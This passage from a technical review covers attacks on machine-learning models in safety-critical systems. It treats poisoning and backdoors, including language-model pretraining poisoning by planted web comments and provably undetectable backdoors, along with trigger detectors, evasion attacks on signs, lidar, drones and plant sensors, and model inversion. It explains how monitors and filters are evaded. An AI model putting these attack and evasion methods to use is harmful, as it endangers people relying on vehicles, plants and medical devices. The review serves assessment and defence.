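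The figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to a fault classifier, because it comes from one simple behaviour in language models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that developers give a chatbot before release. When they continued training on clean text in a related experiment, the backdoor slowly weakened.

Getting 250 documents into a training set also takes many more than 250 attempts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of passing all the developer's filters and reaching the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant comments on about 192,000 pages (250 / 0.0013), which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting.

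### Triggers in the physical world

For a camera or a laser scanner, the trigger can be an ordinary object. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses a traffic cone. In four real driving scenarios, with the cone in different positions, the poisoned model made the lane-detection errors the attacker intended. The paper also describes a second trigger that looks like mud. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) attacks models that label every pixel of a driving scene, using a printable pattern as the trigger. The attacker can restrict the pattern to work only under a further condition, such as when it is stuck to the back of a red car. Testers are unlikely to come across that combination by chance.

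*MOBA* (2025) attacks models that detect objects with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. The trigger is a material that reflects the laser in a particular way, causing the box the model draws around an object to shrink or disappear. The attack also worked on models that combine LiDAR with a camera. A second sensor, which often catches the first one's errors, may not help if a single poisoned model processes data from both.

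Fewer studies cover industrial models, and they assume the attacker has extensive access. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reports successful attacks on models that find faults in electrical networks when 10% of the training data is poisoned. Supplying a tenth of a utility's fault records would be hard for an outsider, but not for a contractor who delivers the whole dataset.

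*Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) attacks models that forecast several signals at once. Its attacker has the full training set but knows nothing about the model that the victim will train on it, which is close to the position of a dishonest data supplier. *BadTime* (2025) assumes a more powerful attacker, who *TimeGuard* (2026) objects must control the entire training pipeline and all the input signals, even though these usually come from separate sources. This objection is weaker for training data in a plant where one database stores every signal, but it still applies when the model is in use, because the attacker would then have to disturb many sensors at once.

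### Backdoors inherited from pre-trained models

Even if an owner's training data is clean, a fine-tuned model can inherit a backdoor from the model it started from. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned models from third parties.

Fine-tuning often changes only the last few layers of a network, because the earlier layers already extract useful features and the owner has too little data to retrain them. An attacker can put the backdoor in those earlier layers. Vassilev and colleagues call this a latent backdoor and describe versions designed to survive fine-tuning on clean data. BadTime reviews an earlier example for sensor signals, BackTransfer, which plants a triangular waveform as a trigger in a pre-trained classifier so that the backdoor carries over when others adapt the model to their own tasks.

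Retraining every layer is safer but offers no guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent (the standard training method) cannot change. The converted network is similar in size, with one extra layer. Changing any single weight does not affect its outputs, so gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the weights. An owner who fine-tunes such a model would see no improvement on new data, which ought to raise suspicion.

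### Filters and certified bounds

Filtering removes suspicious records before training. One early method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), adds each record to the training set and drops it if accuracy gets worse. Other methods look for outliers, or group records by how the network represents them internally and inspect any small separate cluster. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that these methods work best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and are less effective against stealthy attacks. They cite tests on malware classifiers where two well-known filters failed against clean-label backdoors. The contractor's readings of 105.9 would pass most outlier tests, since clean data occasionally contains such values. Tracking where the data came from can help when its content looks normal.

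A certified defence guarantees that a decision will not change if the number of poisoned records stays below a known limit, so the developer does not have to find them. In Deep Partition Aggregation, the developer divides the training records into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote. Each poisoned record ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 40 of 50 models classify a reading as a fault and 10 as normal. Adding 14 records could at most narrow the vote to 26 against 24, so the decision would stand whatever those records contained, but adding 15 could force a tie.

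This defence reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data. To withstand 50 poisoned readings, even a unanimous vote needs at least 101 models, so each would learn from only about ten of the alarm's 1,050 readings. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a language-model developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on a small fraction of the text. The guarantee also assumes that the models share nothing an attacker could have tampered with. If they all start from the same poisoned pre-trained model, they may all respond to its trigger.

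### Searching a finished model for triggers

An assessor who receives a finished model may have no training data to filter. Trigger reconstruction needs only the model and some clean inputs. The first such method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a pattern that makes the model assign all test inputs to a particular class. If a very small pattern is enough for one class, the model probably has a backdoor targeting that class.

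The search generally assumes a fixed pattern in a fixed place. A trigger that changes with the input, or a natural feature such as a reflection, may escape it. Gao and colleagues add that large triggers reportedly evade Neural Cleanse. They infer from its published results that it stops working if more than about 37% of the classes have their own triggers. Failing to find a trigger is therefore fairly weak evidence that there is none.

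STRIP, the defence that Gao and colleagues propose, checks inputs while the model is in service. It overlays each incoming image with, for example, 100 other images, one at a time, and runs the model on each mixture. A clean picture of an eight mixed with other digits should produce many different answers. If the picture carries a trigger that works on any image, the answer stays the same. STRIP measures this variation by averaging the entropy, −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, over the mixtures, where yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. It flags an input if this average is unusually low.

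The user sets the cut-off from clean inputs. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the entropy of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the user accepts false alarms on 1% of clean images, the cut-off is 0.28. The highest entropy among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001 for one trigger and 0.005 for another, so STRIP caught all of them. On handwritten digits with the square trigger, it missed 1.85% of triggered images at the same false-alarm rate, although the paper's summary gives an overall figure of less than 1%.

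False alarms and delay both matter in a safety system. At ten images per second, a 1% false alarm rate means six false alarms a minute. With only ten overlays, the check added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that otherwise took 4.6 milliseconds.

The European standards body ETSI cites both STRIP and Neural Cleanse in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), so an assessor may well be offered STRIP as evidence before a system enters service. At that point there are usually no triggered inputs to test it with. Clean inputs are enough to set STRIP's cut-off and measure its false alarm rate and delay, but not to measure how many triggered inputs it would miss. They also cannot rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs too.

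The developer can learn a little more by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model and checking whether STRIP catches it. Gao and colleagues measured their miss rates this way. The result applies to the planted trigger and others like it, but an attacker can choose a trigger that works only on certain classes, so that overlaying other images changes the prediction. Gao and colleagues built one that succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven chosen classes, and they acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers if the defender has no examples.

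Attackers can also target the entropy itself. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) retrained a model until clean and triggered inputs had nearly the same entropy, and the trigger still worked 95.16% of the time. In a very small test in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images.

For these reasons, STRIP should be used as a monitor in service, not as an acceptance test. Even as a monitor, it would need adapting for a vibration sensor. Gao and colleagues tested only images, and a fault detector that outputs "normal" nearly all the time may give constant predictions for clean signals.

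### When can nobody detect a backdoor?

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are undetectable under specific assumptions. The attacker is the company that trains the model, and the inspector can run only computations that finish in a reasonable (polynomial) time. The paper's two main constructions make different assumptions about what the inspector can see.

One type of backdoor can be added to any classifier. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the check overrides the classifier's output whenever an input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only send queries will never find such an input, provided one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, on which most of cryptography relies). Someone who inspects the model might notice the check, but still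 could not produce an input that activates it.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who sees all the parameters and the training data. It applies only to networks with a single hidden layer of random features, where training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A similar version for another type of network assumes instead that a certain statistical problem is hard.

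Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this fully hidden kind could survive the training of modern networks, which adjusts all of their many layers. Their result does show that inspection cannot be guaranteed to find every backdoor. They suggest defenses that don't depend on detection, such as having the customer supply the random numbers, or adding noise to each input once the model is in use. Noise helps only if it is larger than the change the attacker makes to the input, and too much of it makes the model inaccurate.

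An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule for triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned records. If training on those records teaches the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so an attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model and already holds representative examples of triggered inputs. An assessor lacks such examples before the system enters service, so the result helps most after an incident, when investigators have recorded inputs to work with.

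### The access each variant needs

The table separates what an attacker has to change before or during training from what remains to be done in service.

| Variant | Access before or during training | Action in service | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy generally | Often a large share of the records or labels | None | Little for label flipping; the model and data for optimised attacks |
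| Drifting alarm threshold | Readings that pass the screen, over several retraining rounds | None | Roughly where the threshold lies |
| Chosen input | A few records; labels not always needed | None, if the input occurs by itself | The chosen input, and often the pre-trained model |
| Backdoor through data | Some records and their labels | Present the trigger | Almost nothing about the model |
| Clean-label backdoor | Records without labels, usually more of them | Present the trigger | Often similar data and a substitute model |
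| Inherited backdoor | The pre-trained model, before the owner gets it | Present the trigger | Roughly how the owner will fine-tune it |
| Direct tampering | The parameters, structure or training code | Usually present the trigger | The model, but not its training data |
| Provably undetectable backdoor | The training process, or just its random numbers | Alter the input with the secret key | Everything about the training |

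## How does evasion work, and can it reach a system through its sensors?

An evasion attacker leaves the finished model alone and looks for an adversarial example, an input usually close to a normal one that produces a wrong output. For an input x whose correct output is y, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

J(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here J is the model's error, θ its fixed parameters, and ε the largest change allowed.

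The size ‖δ‖ depends on which norm is used. Limiting the ℓ∞ norm to ε means that no single input value may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so limiting it limits the total change. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values change, regardless of how much, which fits a plant where an attacker controls four sensors completely and the rest not at all. Research on images mostly uses small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits to represent changes a person would not notice, so an attacker has no reason to respect these limits if nobody looks at the input.

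### Finding the change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a method that needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓJ to find whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the error, then moves every value by the full ε in that direction.

A linear model shows how tiny input changes can change a model's decision. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the average absolute weight is 0.1. An attacker who changes each input by 0.01, in whichever direction lowers the score, reduces it by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. If the model reports a fault when the score is above zero, a faulty machine that scored 6 now scores −4 and passes as healthy. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because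 most of it cancels out. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, the noise typically shifts the score by only about 0.1, so tests with random noise can miss a model's vulnerability to attack.

Evasion is harder when a model has fewer inputs. With 12 sensor readings instead of 10,000, the same change shifts the score by at most about 0.012, so the attacker would need much larger changes. But a vibration model that takes in 10,000 raw samples at a time is as exposed as an image classifier.

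Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a system can't rely on low confidence to reveal an attack. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because these networks behave almost like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, so it is less clear why the method works.

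The iterated form takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

The iterative method starts from x₀ = x. The step size α is smaller than ε, and Clip keeps every value within ε of the original. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues introduced this version in 2016. It usually finds stronger attacks than the one-step method because it can follow curves in the loss function that a single step misses. A supplier's tests are therefore weak if they use only the one-step method.

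### Attacking without the parameters

Both formulas use the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters. An attacker who can only send queries can estimate the gradient by slightly changing each input value in turn and seeing how the score changes. For an input with 10,000 values, one estimate takes 10,001 queries. Random search often takes fewer. The attacker repeatedly makes a random change and keeps it if the error rises. If the model returns only a decision, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong answer and move it gradually towards the original, keeping only steps that leave the answer wrong.

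All of these methods require many queries that nobody notices, which is unrealistic for a model whose job is to detect attacks. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) rule out queries because each failed attempt could set off the alarm.

In a transfer attack, the attacker instead prepares the inputs on a substitute model that they have bought, stolen or trained. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 40.9% of altered digits prepared on a second network, against 89.4% of those prepared on the network itself. Transfer rates vary so widely between models that a rate measured on one pair is a poor guide to the rate for another.

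### Signs, patches and projected light

A person standing by the road can't set pixel values. The camera sees a sign from changing distances and angles and in changing light, and a pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next. Attackers therefore optimise the average over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation:

maximise the average over views t of J(θ, t(x + δ), y)

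Physical evasion attacks usually confine the change to a sticker or poster but allow any colours within it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that optimised printed patches of this kind fool the vision systems of small drones more than 80% of the time, without any access to the drone. It also reports that researchers have tested most defences only in simulation or controlled laboratories.

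The attacker doesn't have to touch the sign. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a vehicle treated projected traffic signs as real. Projected light leaves no trace for investigators to find, but it works poorly in bright daylight.

The stop sign became the standard target early on. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six attacks published between 2017 and 2024 that used stickers or posters in physical tests to make systems miss real signs or detect false ones. Three of them, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), had reported success rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% when the attacker knew the model. Most of the targets were research models, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled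 the system in a commercial car, without knowledge of its model. These experiments showed that the attacks were possible, but not how many cars on the road they would affect.

### Testing commercial cars

Wang and colleagues presented the first large test of this question at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), so there were five functions to attack. The researchers reproduced the attacks RP2, SIB and FTE and prepared each on two public models, so each function faced six attacks, for 30 combinations. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when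 the driver needed it.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three runs in the other two. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues think that sign memory is one of the main reasons. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. These cars store a sign after a single detection, so an attacker hiding a real sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, while an attacker creating a false one has to succeed only once.

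Suppose the car has m separate chances to store a sign and the attack works with probability x each time. Then

- hiding succeeds with probability xᵐ;
- appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. Earlier papers averaged success over single camera frames, which would have given both attacks a score of 50%. Wang and colleagues measured the three hiding attacks again on research models, with full knowledge of the models' parameters, and then accounted for memory.

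| Attack on a stop sign | Average success per frame | Estimated success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, so the car can still detect the sign at close range and store it. The appearing version of SIB worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, yet its estimated success rate with memory was 87.6%. The formula treats each chance as independent, but a sticker that works at 20 metres on a given day probably has a better than average chance of working at 15 metres, so the true rates for hiding may be somewhat higher.

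Memory can't explain all the failures, because all six attacks failed on the one car without memory, which recognised stop signs. Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of a car that has memory. Differences between the cars' models and the public ones probably explain much of the rest.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, against about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so it had roughly seven times as long to recognise the sign once. With only three runs, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues explain that the daylight would have changed during a longer series of runs. They did not test appearing attacks on the cars, although their analysis suggests these are more promising.

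For a threat model, the average of 6.67% matters less than the two attacks that worked every time. An attacker who bought the vulnerable car and tried all six signs on it would have found both. The low average is reassuring mainly when the attacker has to choose a sign without testing it first.

### Lidar and radar

A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. An attacker who sends back a copy of the pulse 40 nanoseconds late makes an object appear 6 metres further away, because light travels 12 metres in that time, enough for 6 metres out and 6 metres back. Radar works on the same principle with radio waves, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on spoofing and jamming it.

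Early lidar attacks could place only a few false points. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), spoofed pulses replayed against Baidu's Apollo driving software failed to create a single obstacle, because a real car produces many more points over a much wider angle. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) considers an attacker with no knowledge of the model who aims a device from the roadside and simulates a vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead. In Baidu's simulator, a false vehicle at that distance made a fast-moving car brake hard enough to risk injuring passengers.

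The equipment has improved a lot since then. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that the best injection attack can now corrupt 99% of the points within an 83-degree sector, and that the best removal attack can erase nearly all real points within 80 degrees. According to *ATLAS* (2026), controlling a 20-degree sector is enough to remove every point belonging to a distant vehicle. It also notes that most tests still use early detectors that process one scan at a time, so nobody knows how well newer detectors would resist these attacks.

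Manufacturers have responded by randomising the timing of the pulses and giving them a recognisable fingerprint. *Navigating Threats* (2024) explains that these measures make it harder to inject a chosen shape. They don't stop removal by rapid laser pulses, an attack that doesn't need to be synchronised with the sensor.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that requires no electronics. The attacker uses ordinary mirrors to redirect the car's lidar beam, which can hide a real object or create a false one. A camera would not show the false object, but because cameras also miss real objects in the dark, the car may brake anyway.

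*SoK* (2025) traces how a hidden object leads to a collision. The lidar detector must miss the object, lidar must outweigh the other sensors when the vehicle combines their data, and the planner must then direct the vehicle into it. The attacker must also keep the object hidden almost continuously at close range.

### Drones, landing systems and infusion pumps

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks drones that automatically follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and moves to keep the box the same size. The attack uses an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracking model draw a much smaller box, as if the person had moved away, so the drone flies closer.

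When they knew the model, the best patterns brought the drone to within half a metre every time. (For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand in these tests.) They then flew three commercial drones ten times each without any knowledge of their software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights; within 6 m in 30%; no crashes |
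| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crash in 60% |
| HoverAir | About 2 m | Crash in 80% |

Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern happens to look a little like a standing person, and it had transferred best between research models, with an average success rate of 18.2%. The patterns that pulled a drone closest when its model was known transferred worst, at 4.0%. An attacker who doesn't know a model's parameters may therefore have to accept a weaker attack that transfers.

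An aircraft that lands by camera would be a more serious target. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that an error in finding the runway carries over into the estimate of the aircraft's position, and applies conformal prediction, which adds a margin around the detected runway based on the model's past errors. The statistical guarantee holds for images similar to those used to set the margin, so it would not cover an attacker's images. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adds a monitor that rejects faulty position estimates, adapted from a consistency check for satellite navigation. The monitor should catch a patch that displaces one corner of the runway, but would probably miss a change that moves all the corners consistently. Test results for ordinary errors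 therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence about attacks.

The clearest physical example in hospitals is an experiment, mentioned in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024), in which attackers shone infrared light at the sensors of infusion pumps and changed the dose patients would have received. Medical imaging is less exposed to this kind of attack because an attacker normally has to alter the digital scan after the machine has taken it, which requires access to the hospital's network or storage.

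### False readings in plants

An attacker can use false readings in a plant in two ways. One is to feed them to the controller, which acts on them and causes damage. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) describes a water-treatment testbed where a false level reading can make a tank run dry, and false valve and pump states can make it overflow. The other is to feed false readings to the monitoring system to hide damage already under way.

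Erba and colleagues studied the second kind. Their target is a detector that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when the difference between the actual and reproduced readings gets too large. The attacker has to find changes δ that keep the mean squared difference low,

(1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))²,

where x̂ᵢ is the detector's reproduction of reading i, while altering only the sensors under the attacker's control. On data from a water-distribution system with 82 sensors, an attacker who altered four of them reduced the detector's recall (the share of attack data it flags) from 0.68 to 0.12.

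An attacker doesn't need the detector's parameters for this. Erba and colleagues also trained a network on intercepted plant data to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. It produced each false reading within milliseconds, fast enough for a real testbed, and worked against three types of detector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites a similar result by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks on a water-treatment plant by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors. The paper's own attack changes only the messages' arrival times, so a defence that checks only the values would miss it.

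All of these attackers have already broken into the plant's network or one of its controllers. Authenticated sensor signals would block most of them, as Erba and colleagues acknowledge. Authentication would not stop the contractor who services the generator's vibration sensor, because he can put a rubber washer under it and the sensor will still correctly sign its readings, even though they no longer match the generator's vibration.

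### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. At each step, the developer attacks the current model and then adjusts the parameters to resist that attack:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Goodfellow and colleagues tried a simple version in 2014, mixing one-step attacks into the training data. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Madry and colleagues later formulated the defence as the two-level problem above and used the iterated attack for the inner level, as *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts. Training this way takes several times as long because every step includes an attack.

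*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models trained in this way with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each set of photographs. CIFAR10 has ten classes of small photographs, CIFAR100 has a hundred, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs.

| Photographs | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model without attack |
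|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

A change of 4/255 is less than 2% of the brightness range, yet the best model misclassifies more than a third of the attacked ImageNet pictures. On unattacked pictures, it also makes more than twice as many mistakes as the best ordinary model (21.2% against 9%). Some of this gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compares models of the same or similar design, the average gap on ImageNet falls to 8.5 percentage points. That is still a lot for a safety function, which constantly handles ordinary inputs and may never be attacked. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

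### Why many defences failed

Many early defences looked robust only because they rounded, compressed or randomised the input, which left the attacker without a useful gradient. The gradient-based attacks in the developers' own tests therefore failed. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model's weak points were still there, and an attacker could find them by replacing the added step with a smooth approximation, averaging over the randomness, or using query-based or transfer attacks.

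Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, partly to expose such cases. One of the four uses random search and needs no gradient. According to *Auto-ART*, they retested more than 50 published defences and found that, for most of them, the reported accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points too high.

Checks on the model's behaviour can fail in the same way. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella against PercepGuard, which raises an alarm when the movement of the tracked box doesn't fit the type of object. It caught 60.7% of the original attacks. The researchers then redesigned the pattern so that the box would move like a pedestrian. PercepGuard caught 2.8% of the new attacks, and the umbrella remained about as effective as before. A detection rate means very little unless the testers designed their attacks with the defence in mind, so an assessor who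 receives one should ask whether they did.

### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence avoids this race by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the output. The method that works best on large models is randomised smoothing. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy, and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for any change with an ℓ2 size below

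R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common answer, p₂ is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

More noise doesn't always give more protection. If σ rises to 1 but the extra noise shifts the model's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the radius falls to about 0.52. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that point to an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures against changes smaller than 0.5.

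The method is also slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls its main weakness. The developer can only estimate p₁ and p₂ by sampling. If one prediction takes 5 milliseconds and the hardware can't process predictions in parallel, 1,000 noisy copies take 5 seconds, which is too long for a car that has to brake.

Most physical attacks are far outside the certified radius. For example, a sticker of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, so the sticker covers 7,500 values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, the ℓ2 size of the change is 0.5 × √7,500 ≈ 43, compared with a certified radius of 0.64. A sticker can also exceed the per-pixel limits used in adversarial training, since it can turn a white pixel black. Researchers have designed separate certificates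 for patches, but Xie and colleagues know of none for models that track objects.

Neither defence helps when the sensor delivers false data. If an attacker has removed every lidar point that belonged to a car, the model has nothing left to recognise. In a plant with 12 scaled readings, a guarantee with a radius of 0.64 would cover a change of 0.64 in one reading, or of 0.18 in each of the 12 at once. That would be useful against small errors, but someone who controls a sensor can choose a larger change.

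### Could the attacker do simpler damage?

Many evasion attacks on the road have a simpler physical equivalent. An attacker who can put a sticker on a stop sign can also unscrew it, and one who can aim a laser at a car could throw a brick instead. Removing a sign takes no knowledge of any model and endangers human drivers as well as automated ones. Even an appearing attack can be replaced by putting up an ordinary stop sign in the wrong place. An assessor should rate access to the sign first, then treat altering the sign and removing it as two ways of using that access.

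The objection is weaker when the attacker has to stay unnoticed. People report missing signs, but a sign with an odd pattern may stay up for months because drivers can still read it. When Xie and colleagues showed their umbrella to 200 people in the United States, only 5.9% found the pattern suspicious. A human driver who can read the altered sign can still stop, so going unnoticed helps the attacker most against vehicles that nobody is supervising.

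In plants, simply cutting a sensor cable may not work, because it usually raises an alarm or triggers a safe shutdown. An attacker who wants a tank to run dry needs the operators to keep seeing a normal level. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings, the obvious way to do this, made detection more likely unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the signals, because the old readings no longer matched the rest of the plant. An attack that used calculated readings instead succeeded with four of the 82 sensors.

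The contractor at the generator is somewhere in between. If the model judges each vibration sensor separately, the rubber washer is probably enough. If it compares vibration with load and temperature, he would have to keep the false signal consistent with readings he doesn't control, which would take a much better understanding of the machine.

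## What does model inversion reveal, and can the leak affect safety?

Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to infer something unknown, whereas evasion changes the input. The attacker runs different possible values through the model and keeps the one that best fits the output and the facts already known. The model keeps working normally, so the operator can notice the attack only through the queries, if at all.

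Researchers use the word "inversion" loosely for attacks that recover different things:

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Most of a person's record and the correct output | A hidden fact, such as a genetic marker |
| Class reconstruction | The name of a class | A typical member, such as a face the model labels as a given employee |
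| Record recovery | Often part of a training record | The rest of that record |
| Membership inference | A complete or partial record | Whether the record was in the training data |

Two reviews classify attribute inference differently. The 2025 SoK (systematisation of knowledge) on privacy-enhancing technologies treats it as a kind of membership inference, while the 2026 SoK on explainable AI treats it as partial inversion. If a supplier claims that a model resists inversion, an assessor should therefore ask which attacks the supplier tried.

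### Working back from a drug dose

The name "model inversion" comes from a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke, and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues trained a linear model on 2,644 patients to predict the dose from genetic markers, age, height, weight and medical history. They then tried to infer a patient's genetic markers from the dose.

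Their attacker can query the model and knows the patient's actual dose and some background facts. The attacker also knows how common each attribute is among patients and how large the model's errors usually are, which researchers often publish. The attack has four steps:

1. List every possible record that matches the known facts.
2. Run each one through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Weight each record by how common its values are, and by how likely the patient's actual dose is given the predicted one.
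4. Add up the weights for each genetic variant and choose the variant with the highest total.

In symbols, the attacker chooses the variant v that maximises

Σ π(y, f(x)) · Πᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ), summed over the candidate records x that contain v.

Here y is the actual dose, f(x) the predicted dose, π the probability of y given that prediction, and pᵢ the frequency of each attribute value.

Suppose only the variant of one gene is unknown to the attacker. The model predicts a dose of 45 mg a week for variant G/G, 33 for A/G and 21 for A/A, and the patient takes 24. If the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8, and the variants occur in 36%, 34% and 30% of patients, the attacker's probabilities become 2%, 38% and 59%. The model therefore changes the attacker's best guess from G/G to A/A.

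The real attack correctly predicted patients' variant of the gene VKORC1 up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained specifically to predict the variant was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For the gene CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing.

The attack on VKORC1 was only 3 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for 853 other patients. Most of the leak therefore comes from the general relationship between gene and dose, which exposes people who never contributed data.

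### What privacy noise did to patients

Fredrikson and colleagues then tested differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result of a computation. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, M is a randomised training program and S is any set of possible models, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

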